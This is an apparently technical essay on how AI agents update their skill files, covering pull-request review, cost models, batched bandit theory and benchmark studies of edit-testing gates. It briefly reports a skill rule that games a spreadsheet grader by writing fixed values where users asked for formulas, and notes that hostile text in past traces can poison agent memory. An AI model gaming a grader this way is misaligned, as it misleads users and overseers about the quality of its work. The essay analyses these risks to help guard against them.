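Dreaming began as a research preview in May 2026 and is still one in documentation recent enough to list Claude Fable 5.2 as a supported model.

### Release by pull request

Software teams review changes through pull requests. A programmer makes the changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which shows the old and new lines side by side, and a colleague merges or closes it. Warp uses the same process for skills. In its example, a second agent reads the past week's corrections to the triage agent every Monday morning. It looks for the cause of each mistake, edits a skill file and opens a pull request. The edit has no effect until the team merges it.

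Warp's triage agent has a shared skill, which serves many code repositories, and a companion skill for the current one. Warp lets the second agent edit only the companion skill, so a bad change that the reviewer misses affects only that repository.

The reviewer mainly judges whether the proposal will hold beyond the case that prompted it. Warp prefers principles to rules, because a list of rules fails in situations nobody foresaw and grows harder to maintain. One of its principles is to confirm that a bug report gives a newcomer enough information to reproduce the problem. This approach suits triage, which is mostly judgment, but it suits the refund agent less well, because no principle would lead the agent to guess that a payment provider now requires a reason code. The skill needs that rule, along with some guidance on choosing the code.

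Warp's guide relies on a reviewer to catch bad edits, with no held-out test, and warns teams against skipping the review to save time. SkillOpt instead accepts an edit that scores higher, even if no one understands why it helped. A pipeline could combine the two methods by running the tests first and putting the scores in the pull request, next to the changed lines.

### The refund agent's Friday release

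Suppose the shop does both. A colleague first marks 60 refund conversations with the correct reason code, because the traces show only which codes the provider accepted. The team adds 30 exchanges and 40 questions about deliveries, and keeps all of them away from the model that writes the edits. A plausible change list, with invented results, might look like this:

```text
Refund agent, release 14
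Evidence: 380 conversations, Monday to Thursday noon

The release changes two skills. Under the refund skill, the agent must now send a reason code with every refund call. It chooses the code that matches the customer's reason, asks if the reason is unclear, and uses "other" only if no code fits. Under the exchange skill, the agent must now ask for the reason for the return and send the matching code when it calls the refund tool.

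Tried and rejected
- Refund skill: "The provider accepts 'other'."
  Refunds with the right code fell from 37 to 9 out of 60.

To undo: redeploy release 13
```

| Held-out test | Tasks | Release 13 | Release 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refund call accepted | 60 | 0 | 59 |
| Refund paid with the right code | 60 | 37 | 54 |
| First exchange call accepted | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Delivery question answered correctly | 40 | 39 | 38 |

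The rejected edit is the one the live agent adopted on Monday. Testing on the 60 marked conversations catches the edit because it checks the code as well as the payment.

The last row is worth examining despite its small numbers. In the conversation that newly fails, a customer asks when a replacement will arrive. The agent loads the exchange skill and, following change 2, asks why the customer is returning the item before it answers. A reviewer could limit the instruction to new exchanges, but the team would then have to rerun the tests. It may decide to release the batch on Friday with a small known fault rather than leave every refund call failing over the weekend.

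After the release, the shop can track how many first calls succeed and how often the agent uses "other". It can also borrow SkillOpt's slow update and run twenty of last week's conversations with both releases. Lin and colleagues also run the same tasks without the skill in the prompt in their experiments. If the refund agent did equally well without the skill, perhaps because the provider had improved its error messages, the shop could delete the skill instead of maintaining it.

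### Where the pipeline breaks

A large batch can still be unrepresentative. Warp's loop collects the mistakes that maintainers correct, but a customer who gives up halfway through a refund leaves no correction to collect. A week of returns in January includes many unwanted presents, so it is a poor guide to returns in August. Held-out tasks from the same week have the same gaps, so a good score on them doesn't reveal the problem. Lin and colleagues' SkillOpt also took its validation cases from the agent's own earlier experience.

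The score can also be misleading. Under one rule in SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill, the agent writes finished values into cells when the grader reads cell values, even if the request mentions formulas such as XLOOKUP. An accountant who asked for a formula would get a number that doesn't update when the data changes. The rule is easy to spot in a short skill file, but SkillOpt's gate was likely to keep it because it raises the score.

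Hostile text can also enter through old traces. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *skillopt-sleep* (2026), a security audit, rated Microsoft's nightly tool safe overall but noted that misleading content in past sessions could end up in the agent's memory or skills. Batching gives the shop time to catch a customer's invented refund policy, but it doesn't help if forty customers copied the same text from a web forum, because the pipeline is designed to detect such repetition.

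Some fixes are out of date when they arrive. If the provider renames its codes on Thursday afternoon, the release that passed its tests at noon is wrong on Friday. The text being edited may also have changed. SkillOpt's edits have to match a unique passage in the skill, so if someone has reworded that line by hand, the edit fails and the conflict is visible. Copying whole files is riskier. When SkillOpt-Sleep copies a staged file over the live one, a correction the user made after staging could survive only in the backup. Dreams have a similar problem, because the agents may keep writing to the old store while the job works on its copy. A developer who then switches to the new store loses those notes, and one who attaches both stores brings back the duplicates.

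Edits can also interfere with each other. SkillOpt tests up to four of them as a bundle, so the other edits' effects can hide a harmful edit or cause a useful one to be rejected. Testing every combination of four edits would take 15 runs of the selection tasks instead of one, and ten edits would take 1,023. SkillOpt's merging instructions forbid two edits to the same passage, which prevents some conflicts but not a contradiction between, say, steps 2 and 9. The problem gets worse across files. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* warns that growing skill libraries are likely to accumulate conflicting content. For example, a test of the refund skill alone would not show that the exchange skill now gives different advice.

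Finally, the longer a team waits between releases, the more edits it has to review at once. Limiting the number of edits per release keeps the review manageable but leaves the remaining faults in service until the next release. SkillOpt's one accepted update for OfficeQA expanded the skill from 145 to 883 tokens, which a careful reviewer can still check line by line. A dream that merges and rewords hundreds of notes is much harder to check, because a missing entry may have been removed for good reason or merged into another note, and the reviewer has to compare the entire old and new stores to find out.

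## What waiting for a release costs, and what it gains

Whether waiting for a reviewed release is worthwhile depends on how often the agent writes a wrong edit, how long a correct one would be delayed, and how soon someone notices a mistake.

### A break-even model for the refund agent

All the numbers in this model are invented. Suppose about a hundred refunds a day begin with a rejected call. The agent recovers from most of these, but ten a day fail and leave the customer waiting for a human colleague. The shop ships a release once a week, after one day of review. If the payment provider is equally likely to change its interface at any point in the week, the next cut-off is 3.5 days away on average, and the review brings the wait to 4.5 days. Waiting therefore results in an average of 4.5 × 10 = 45 failures.

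A correct live edit avoids almost all of them. A wrong one leaves the original fault in place until the release. Suppose it also adds 20 failures a day for three days, until someone notices and undoes it, which makes 60 more. If p is the probability that a live edit is wrong, live editing costs p × (45 + 60) failures on average, while waiting always costs 45. Live editing pays if

p < 45 / (45 + 60) = 45/105 ≈ 43%.

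If the shop notices a wrong edit within one day, the added harm falls to 20 failures and the threshold rises to 45/65, or about 69%. Better monitoring makes live editing more attractive even if the agent's edits don't improve. Faster releases make it less attractive because they shorten the wait it avoids. The percentages in the table are the highest error rates at which live editing is expected to cause no more failures than waiting for a release.

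| How the shop ships fixes | Failures while waiting | Wrong edit noticed after 1 day | After 3 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly release, one day of review | 45 | 69% | 43% | 7% |
| Daily release, one day of review | 15 | 43% | 20% | 2% |
| Each fix on its own, one day of review | 10 | 33% | 14% | 2% |

The last column applies to a mistake like the reason code "other", which produces no error message. The model is too simple for that patch, which stops the rejected calls and so prevents the 45 failures, but causes harm later in the accounts. The model also counts every failure equally. If each failure caused by a wrong edit costs the shop five times as much as an ordinary one, the weekly threshold drops from 43% to 45/345, or about 13%. Reviewers also make mistakes. If one release in ten contains an error that adds 60 failures, waiting leads to 51 failures on average,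 and the threshold rises to about 49%.

The shop can count its failures and measure its delays, but p is harder to estimate. It depends on the model, the kind of edit and the evidence behind the edit, so the shop can't simply take the share of harmful edits in a benchmark. An agent that copies a missing field name from an error message will probably be wrong less often than one that guesses why a customer was annoyed.

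### How few batches can be enough

Statisticians studied the cost of delayed learning long before anyone deployed agents, because doctors in a clinical trial treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, treated this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. Over T rounds, if μ* is the average reward of the best option and aₜ is the option chosen in round t, the regret is

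R(T) = T·μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)].

With two options whose averages differ by Δ, expected regret equals Δ times the expected number of rounds spent on the worse one. A decision maker who can react after every round can keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T for any Δ between 0 and 1, and no method can guarantee a lower order in the worst case.

Now divide the T rounds into M batches, with results available only at the end of each. Perchet and colleagues' policy tries both options equally often within a batch and then runs a statistical test. Once one option clearly wins, it gets all the remaining rounds. If the test is still undecided before the last batch, the policy picks the option with the higher average so far. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is

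T^(1/2 + 1/(2(2ᴹ − 1))),

and no policy with M batches can do better. The second term in the exponent is the price of batching, and each extra batch cuts it by more than half. For a million rounds the formula gives these values:

| Batches | Exponent of T | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
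| One per round | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Batching increases regret by only a constant factor once 2ᴹ is about as large as ln T, where M is the number of batches and T the number of rounds. About log₂ ln T batches are therefore enough to reach the √T rate. For T = 1,000,000, ln T is 13.8 and log₂ 13.8 is about 3.8, so four batches are enough, and a billion rounds would need five.

This describes how the required number of batches grows and does not guarantee that four batches suffice for a million rounds. The theorem applies only when 2ᴹ is at most ln(2T)/6, which is about 2.4 for a million rounds, so it does not cover even two batches. In simulations with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, however, the policy with five batches had lower regret than UCB2, an established algorithm that used roughly 50. UCB2 did better in most other simulated settings, but it used many more batches.

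In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the result to any fixed number of options. They showed that on the order of log log T batches are necessary and sufficient to match the best achievable worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors, and that adjusting the batch lengths as results come in barely helps. Also requiring very low regret when one option is far better than the others takes on the order of log T batches.

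Batch lengths matter a great deal. With four batches and a million rounds, Perchet and colleagues' formulas place the three decision points at about 2,700, 37,000 and 139,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. Four equal batches would put the first decision at 250,000 rounds, after 125,000 of them had gone to the worse option. Weekly releases are also equal batches, so by this reasoning a team should instead revise a new skill soon after it goes into service and can wait longer between releases as the skill matures.

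### Why the result does not carry over directly

These theorems assume that the average rewards never change, and the refund agent's trouble begins precisely because something does. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, worked out what a single change can do. Suppose two options pay nothing at first, and then, at a random round, one of them starts paying 1 per round and continues to the end. The change falls inside some batch. On average, half of that batch is still to come, and the decision maker has no hint which option has improved, so any plan for the rest of the batch misses half the available reward. The expected loss is a quarter of the batch's length. Over B batches it comes to at least

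T / (4B).

For a million rounds and four batches, this bound is 62,500, far above the 1,000 or so of the stable case. Lowering it to 1,000 takes 250 batches. Adjusting the batch lengths doesn't help, because the earlier results can't be used to predict the change. The cost model includes the same effect on a smaller scale, since its 3.5 days are half of a weekly batch.

A change also makes old evidence less useful. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) describes a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. More observations make an average less noisy, but older ones may be out of date. If the shop pools traces from before and after the provider's change, most of them may show the old refund call succeeding.

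The theorems also assume a fixed list of options, while an agent has to write its own. Regret compares each choice with the best option on the list. If the list contains only "send no code" and "always send 'other'", a policy can have almost no regret and still file every refund wrongly. The right code also depends on the customer's reason. *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) covers problems where the best choice depends on the circumstances. Its lower bound on regret also falls as the number of batches rises, but someone still has to supply the options.

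The bandit policy learns by giving different options to different patients at the same time. A company that gives every customer the same release gets no direct evidence about the alternatives unless it tests them separately or splits its traffic.

### Adding lessons one at a time or pooling them

Experiments with agents are closer to the shop's problem, but researchers comparing update schedules can easily confuse several causes. *SEAGym* (2026), an environment for testing self-improving agents, has separate settings for batch size, update frequency and task reuse. This lets researchers check whether a gain comes from the update rule, more varied evidence in each update, more frequent updates or repeating the same tasks.

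In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) held most of this constant. They ran agents on 200 spreadsheet tasks, starting from Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, and collected about 70 lessons from failed attempts. In one version, the system edited the skill after each trace, so every edit built on the earlier ones, and in another it edited after every four traces. In the third, separate copies of the model each studied a trace and proposed a patch to the original skill, and the system then merged all the patches at once. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion and 35 billion parameters, each wrote and used their own skill.

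In a similar comparison on mathematics, the agents learned from one set of questions and then took the 2026 AIME, a 30-problem competition. The table shows the percentage correct. The starting point is Anthropic's skill in the spreadsheet test and no skill in the mathematics test.

| How the system added lessons | Spreadsheets, 122B | Spreadsheets, 35B | AIME, 122B | AIME, 35B | Time to write the spreadsheet skill |
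|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48.3 | 9.7 | 90.4 | 83.3 | |
| After each trace | 61.8 | 26.0 | 85.8 | 81.7 | 60 minutes |
| After every four traces | 59.0 | 26.2 | 91.7 | 68.3 | 15 minutes |
| All at once | 65.8 | 27.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 3 minutes |

Most of the improvement on spreadsheets came from learning by either method. Pooling added four points for the larger model, about eight tasks out of 200, and the pooled skill's gain over the starting point had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across three runs. Firmer evidence comes from a larger set of spreadsheet tasks, where pooling led by about two points for the larger model but editing after each trace led by about two points for the smaller one. The AIME results are more worrying for editing after each trace, since three of its four scores were no better than pooling's and lower than those with no skill.

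Ni and colleagues instruct the merging model to prefer edits that recur across independent patches. In one run with 323 patches, 55% supported recalculating formulas after writing them, then checking the result. Rare lessons went into separate reference files, which the agent opens only when needed. A single patch can also have wide side effects. When the researchers added patches one by one, one step fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. The broken tasks were usually unrelated to the fault that the patch addressed.

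Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about live agents. The three minutes cover only writing the skill, which is fast because many copies of the model work in parallel. They don't include the days a company may need to collect the traces. The researchers also scored only the finished skills, so an agent that learned from its first failure and avoided the next ten would get no credit for avoiding them.

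### Freezing the text or updating it in service

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, did count performance during learning. Their system, ACE, keeps a playbook, a list of short strategies and warnings that the agent reads before each task. One model role carries out the task, another draws lessons from the trace, and a third turns them into small additions to the playbook. In the offline setting, ACE learns from a set of training tasks, using each up to five times, and the playbook stays fixed during the test. In the online setting, the agent takes the test tasks in order, answering each with the current playbook before updating it.

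The comparison is between learning before service and learning during it. It does not test pooling, because both settings add lessons after every task. All three roles used DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld tests agents on everyday apps such as email, FiNER tests them on labeling items in financial filings, and Formula covers financial calculations.

| When ACE learned | Correct answers available for learning? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
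|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Before the test | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Before the test | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| During the test | Yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| During the test | No | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Before and during the test | Not during the test | 59.5 | – | – |

Learning beforehand scored higher in every direct comparison, but the scores measure different things. The online score includes the early tasks, when the agent's playbook was almost empty, while the offline score leaves out every failure during training. For a company, those failures are part of the downside of waiting. The offline setting also benefits from repeated passes through the training tasks, whereas a deployed agent meets each customer's problem only once. With correct answers available and only one pass, the offline AppWorld score was 56.8 instead of 59.4.

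The AppWorld average combines two opposite results. Without correct answers, the agent that learned during the test completed fewer of the normal tasks than the one with a frozen playbook (67.9% against 75.0%) but more of the challenge tasks (61.4% against 54.4%). One plausible explanation is that the training tasks prepared the agent less well for the challenge set, so learning during the test helped more there.

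The clearest warning for the refund agent comes from FiNER, where an agent that learned during the test without access to the correct answers scored 3.4 points lower than one that never learned. In AppWorld, an agent can tell something is wrong when its code crashes, but a wrong label in a financial filing produces no such signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unreliable feedback can fill the playbook with misleading lessons. The refund agent gets similarly unreliable feedback when the payment provider accepts "other."

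Frequent updates can also erase useful notes if each one rewrites the whole text. Zhang and colleagues observed this in an older method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 updates its notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next update shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached without notes. ACE avoids this by adding or changing individual entries. A reviewer checking the update before release would easily notice that 99% of the text was gone.

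### Systems with more than one rhythm

Some systems hold the text fixed for a short stretch, so learning is delayed only briefly. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents on company disclosures, runs up to 16 tasks with the same frozen skills and applies updates only after assessing all of them. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) calls a similar arrangement "online". Its computer-use agent, which operates desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard, works through a complete set of tasks with a frozen skill library, and the system then edits the library for the next round.

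They compared this agent with an identical one whose library stayed empty. The models stayed fixed, with EvoCUA-32B choosing the actions and Kimi K2.5 writing the skills. After five rounds in which both libraries were empty, the learning agent's average score was higher in all four programs, by 5.7 percentage points in the image editor GIMP, 11.8 in LibreOffice Writer, 12.4 in the mail program Thunderbird and 18.6 in the media player VLC. These gaps are hard to interpret because each condition had only one run per program. In Writer, the learning agent was already 9.1 points ahead before it had any skills. The tasks also repeated every round, so the gains don't show how the agent would handle new ones.

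The study does not compare update rhythms, but it shows that repeated editing can fail to help. One GIMP skill, for adding transparency to an image, was edited many times, yet the task that had prompted the skill succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds. The agent may have been unable to find or click the right control, which no instruction would fix. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) likewise found that frequent updates do not indicate useful learning, although it used only 30 test tasks per condition and its results can't be traced to particular updates.

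*SELM* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) combines fast and slow updates to a library of up to 30 skills. The fast update follows each batch of training tasks and adds, edits or removes skills. The slow update, modeled on SkillOpt's, follows a full pass through the tasks and can also write "meta skills", which give general guidance drawn from the whole pass. Either update takes effect only if it raises the score on a separate selection set. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench with parts of the system removed.

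| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.5% |
| Without meta skills | 53.1% |
| Without meta skills and slow updates | 42.7% |
| Without the test on the selection set | 42.5% |
| No skills at all | 44.3% |

Slow updates appear to account for about ten points. Without them, the library did slightly worse than no library, even though every fast update had raised the score on the selection tasks. Either those gains did not carry over to new tasks, or scores vary considerably from run to run. Removing SkillOpt's slow update and private notes caused a large loss only on SpreadsheetBench, so the benefit may be particular to spreadsheet work. SELM makes both its fast and slow updates during training, so even its fast update is much more cautious than an untested live edit.

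### Which fixes can wait

The break-even model's results differ greatly between kinds of edit. In the table, the shop's average wait is still 4.5 days, and the numbers are again invented.

| Edit | Failures per day without it | Extra failures per day if it is wrong | Days until someone notices | Live editing pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed refund tool, shared skill | 10 | 20 | 3 | 43% |
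| One user's preference, private note | 2 | 2 | 1 | 82% |
| Rare failure, shared skill | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 4% |

Speed matters most when a tool changes, because the same fault then recurs in every conversation and a single trace may show how to fix it. Waiting for more traces of the same rejected call adds failures but little information. Waiting also adds little information when a user states a preference. If a colleague at the shop asks the agent to write its daily report in Danish, the choice is theirs, and a week of other people's conversations would add nothing. A mistake in the report's language affects one reader, who will probably notice it the next morning.

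It is better to wait for more than one case of a rare failure before trying to fix it. Suppose the shop handles 100 refunds a day and one in 200 fails because the customer paid partly with a gift card. The chance of seeing two or more such failures is about 9% in a day and 86% in a week. With only one case, neither a model nor a person can easily tell whether the gift card, the amount or the customer's unusual wording caused the failure. If the agent guesses and edits the shared refund skill, the edit can help one customer every two days if it is right, but a mistake can affect all 100 refunds a day.

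Editing a shared skill is riskier because its readers differ from the people who prompted the edit. In Hu, Liang and Zhu's GIMP experiment, 43% of the agent's skill requests were for skills that originated in a different task. A lesson that fits its first task may do harm in the next, and only evidence from several kinds of task would reveal that harm. SkillOpt's gains from varied training tasks also suggest that such evidence is useful.

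An agent can also collect evidence as it works without acting on each piece immediately. One memory method that Lin and colleagues tested activates a rule only after several episodes support it, rather than on a fixed schedule, so a common fault leads to a rule sooner than a rare one.

The refund problem contains both kinds of lesson. The provider's error message is enough to show that every call needs a reason code, and ten refunds fail each day the agent goes without that rule. The rule for choosing a code depends on many customers' reasons for returning things. The shop could deploy the first rule within a day and have the agent ask a colleague which code to send until Friday's release adds the second.

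## Testing whether an edit is an improvement

The break-even model depends on p, the probability that a live edit is wrong. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring p for an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks fall into six families, such as heating or cleaning an object. The agent had one skill file for each family. After each attempt at a task, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rewrote the whole file from its current version and the trace of that one attempt.

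The researchers scored each skill by the share of 100 tasks from the same family that the agent completed with it, trying each task once. The model that rewrote the skills never saw these tasks. They then compared each rewrite with its parent, the skill it started from, which could also be an empty file. Of 1,137 rewrites, 50.0% scored above the parent, 42.2% scored below it and the rest tied. Training the same model further with reinforcement learning hardly helped, as 40.0% of the 900 rewrites it then wrote scored below their parents.

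These shares don't give p directly, because a score from 100 tasks is noisy. If the runs are independent and success is near 50%, the difference between two such scores has a standard error (the typical chance deviation) of about seven points. About 8% of rewrites would then lose ten points or more by chance even if none of them changed anything, and 7.7% of the first writer's rewrites lost that much. Both skills were tested on the same 100 tasks, which removes part of the noise, so some of the losses are probably real, but a single score can't show which ones.

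### A selector trained before deployment

Running 100 tasks after every live edit would take far more computation than the task that prompted the edit. EvoGuard does the expensive scoring once, before deployment, and trains a small model to predict the result:

1. The agent works through training tasks. For each one it draws a random skill from a pool and attempts the task. A writer then rewrites the skill, and the new version joins the pool. Both writers contribute, so the pool contains good and poor skills.
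2. The researchers score every skill on the 100 private tasks of its family.
3. They pair skills from the same family and keep only pairs whose scores differ by at least ten points, since smaller gaps could easily be noise. ALFWorld yielded 24,000 training pairs.
4. They train a copy of Qwen3-4B as a selector. It receives a description of the family and two skills in random order, and learns to complete the sentence "The better skill is Skill" with A or B.

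In deployment, the selector compares the current skill with each rewrite in one forward pass, a single run of the model that produces no text. It picks the version whose letter label the model gives the higher probability. This takes 24 milliseconds. The selector's input includes neither the trace nor the outcome of the task, so its choice depends only on the wording.

The selector picked the better skill 95.0% of the time on pairs of skills it had not trained on. It was right 86.3% of the time when comparing a skill with its rewrite, which is the comparison it makes once deployed. It accepted about 43% of rewrites, and the skills in use averaged 361 to 371 tokens, compared with more than 550 when the agent adopted every rewrite. Wang, Bai and colleagues think the selector favors general advice over details from one episode. The table shows success rates in percent, and the ALFWorld columns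 average tasks in familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

| How the agent handled rewrites | ALFWorld, 4B and 8B agents | ALFWorld, 32B agent | ScienceWorld (science experiments) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 36.7 | 54.9 | 10.2 | 26.1 |
| Adopt every rewrite | 45.5 | 57.4 | 9.4 | 25.7 |
| Untrained judge, direct answer | 45.5 | 60.6 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained judge, reasons first | 45.6 | 59.9 | 10.8 | 25.3 |
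| EvoGuard | 56.5 | 69.2 | 15.3 | 28.4 |

With the smaller agents, asking an untrained model to judge each rewrite was no better than accepting everything. When the researchers read the untrained model's preference directly from its scores for A and B, it chose A for 72% of the pairs. When the two skills swapped places, it kept the same choice only 55.6% of the time. With the 32B agent, the judges were a few points ahead of accepting everything, but picking a past version at random did slightly better than the judges, at 61.8%. The judge had 4 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might do better.

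A selector can't produce a good skill if all the rewrites it chooses from are bad. When the 32B agent had to heat objects in unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded 50.7% of the time without a skill, 33.3% with EvoGuard, and 15.9% when it adopted every rewrite. All the agents used Qwen models, no task involved a real customer or a live system, and each benchmark needed its own selector.

The preparation also takes more than 200,000 task runs, because each of the 2,037 rewrites is scored on 100 tasks. A team that tested every live edit on 100 tasks would reach that total only after about two thousand edits. A selector could be worth preparing for a product whose agents rewrite skills for thousands of users, but the online shop would do better to test its few edits directly.

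### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions on n tasks each, the runs are independent, and both succeed at a rate of about s. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√(2s(1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.5 this is √(0.5/n). A five-point difference equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

n = 4 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 800.

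Even 800 tasks per version are too few for a dependable test. An edit that is five points better would pass only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below five points as above it. The last column of the table gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing.

| True difference | Tasks per version for two standard errors | For an 80% chance of detection |
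|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points | 200 | 400 |
| 5 points | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | 10,000 |

In the shop's invented Friday test, the number of refunds with the right code rose from 37 to 54 out of 60. This gain of 28 percentage points is nearly four standard errors, so 60 tasks were more than enough to detect it. The drop from 39 to 38 correct answers to delivery questions could reflect no effect or a harm of several points.

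Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed. Some tasks are easy and some hopeless whichever skill the agent has, and these no longer add noise. Only tasks on which the two versions get different results matter. If d is the share of such tasks and Δ the difference to detect, two standard errors require roughly

n = 4d/Δ².

If two versions each succeed on about 50% of tasks and their results are unrelated, they would differ on half the tasks, and detecting a five-point difference in success rate would take 800 tasks. If they differ on 20% of tasks, 320 are enough, and if they differ on 10%, 160 are enough. Some of these differences come from the model itself, which may solve a task once and fail it the next time with the same skill.

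*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked how many fewer items a paired test needs, using 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer items in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction could be larger for two versions of one skill used by the same model, since they may well agree more often than two different models do.

Even a paired test can still miss real improvements when it has few tasks. According to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), an exact test on 60 tasks needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, so it can't detect a gain below ten percentage points. A change that truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would pass only 7.9% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

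### Lucky edits and worn-out test sets

SkillOpt's gate accepts any edit that raises the average, however slightly. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead count wins, the tasks an edit fixes, and losses, the tasks it breaks. If an edit makes no difference overall, each changed result is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The chance of at least w wins among m changed results is then

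[C(m, w) + C(m, w + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k results out of m. Five wins and three losses would happen by luck 36% of the time, so SAGE rejects the edit although the average went up. Eight wins and no losses would happen only 0.4% of the time. SAGE can also give a broken task more weight than a fixed one, and it limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

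The researchers left the rest of SkillOpt unchanged and compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four open models. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations. With DeepSeek-V4 on the mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78, and accepted edits broke none of the previously solved tasks, down from 36.5%. These results suggest that a stricter gate than SkillOpt's is worth having.

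A strict gate can also stop an agent from learning. *PACE* (2026) reports that agents using small models accepted 13 to 21 edits per run when any rise in the score was enough. Retesting without random sampling found no real improvement in 72% to 100% of those edits, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Every gate with a statistical test accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. Under PACE's own gate, accuracy neither fell nor rose.

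Testing many edits on the same tasks can also lead to false acceptances. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three causes. First, picking the best-scoring of several candidates favors the luckiest. Second, testing more edits makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of twenty will pass with probability 64%. These two problems would exist even if every test used new tasks, but the third comes from reusing them. When earlier scores guide later edits, the edits gradually adapt to those particular tasks, and the score rises even if the agent is no better at anything else.

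Under REUSE, the editing model learns only whether each candidate passed, not its score or which tasks it failed. REUSE also requires stronger evidence as the number of rounds and accepted edits grows. With one candidate per round, a 5% overall risk of any false acceptance, and versions that differ on 10% of tasks, its formula puts the threshold for detecting a five-point gain at about 410 tasks in the first round and about 1,830 by round 20, after five accepted edits. SkillOpt's buffer of rejected edits would break the conditions for the guarantee against false acceptances, because it reveals how far the score fell.

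Sun and colleagues tested REUSE over 200 rounds in which a model adjusted a program that classifies land by forest cover type. REUSE had no false acceptances, compared with as many as 20.7% for other methods, and its final program was almost as accurate as the best alternative. But their test sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples and scoring each candidate took little compute, while every test task for the shop is a whole conversation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also points out that a stronger correction for reuse can reject useful edits as well as those that scored well by chance.

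### Scores that don't carry over

An edit that passes a fair test may still help only under that test's conditions. Lin and colleagues checked for this when they compared five skill-editing methods in a simulated financial market. An agent traded through five episodes and could update its skill after each. The researchers froze a copy after every update and tested it on episodes not used for learning.

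All scores in the table are relative to an agent that never learned. Under changed conditions, the agent saw the market data in a different form or faced different opponents. The last column measures forgetting, which is how much of an earlier ability the agent lost after learning three unrelated things, in the worst tenth of cases, so lower is better.

| Method | Test before saving an edit | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Forgetting, worst tenth |
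|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | Average score, with a limit on single losses | +1.60 | +0.54 | −1.66 |
| SkillOpt | Average score | +0.76 | −0.27 | +5.20 |
| Trace2Skill | Format only | +0.82 | +0.29 | −3.14 |
| SkillX | Format only | +0.25 | −0.09 | −5.11 |
| SkillGrad | Format only | +0.56 | −0.38 | −2.11 |

SkillOpt tested its edits but still did worse than Trace2Skill. SkillOpt's validation cases came from the same few episodes as its lessons, so they were unlikely to reveal an edit that helped only in those episodes. SkillBoost did best in both kinds of condition, but used 2.4 times as many extra tokens as SkillOpt. In other episodes, the market's behavior changed partway through, much as the payment provider's rules did, and no method reliably learned the new pattern within two updates.

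Lin and colleagues also ran one updater with and without safeguards that require an improvement and reject regressions.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with the later held-out result | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that helped on held-out episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |

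The safeguards worked mainly by accepting far fewer edits, not by making validation better at predicting which edits would help. This caution still raised scores under changed conditions by 1.42. Offering the updater four candidates instead of one made the best candidate stronger but lowered scores under changed conditions by 1.46, evidently because validation was too unreliable for choosing among several options.

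### What a test has to check

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a skill made an agent worse. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same task with different skills, or with none, and looked for pairs of runs where one failed and the other passed. They also looked for pairs where both passed but one used more tokens and more time, including at least twice as much of one or the other. After reviewing the candidates by hand, they had 125 failures and 182 cases of excess token and time use. Because they searched for such cases, these counts don't show how often skills do harm.

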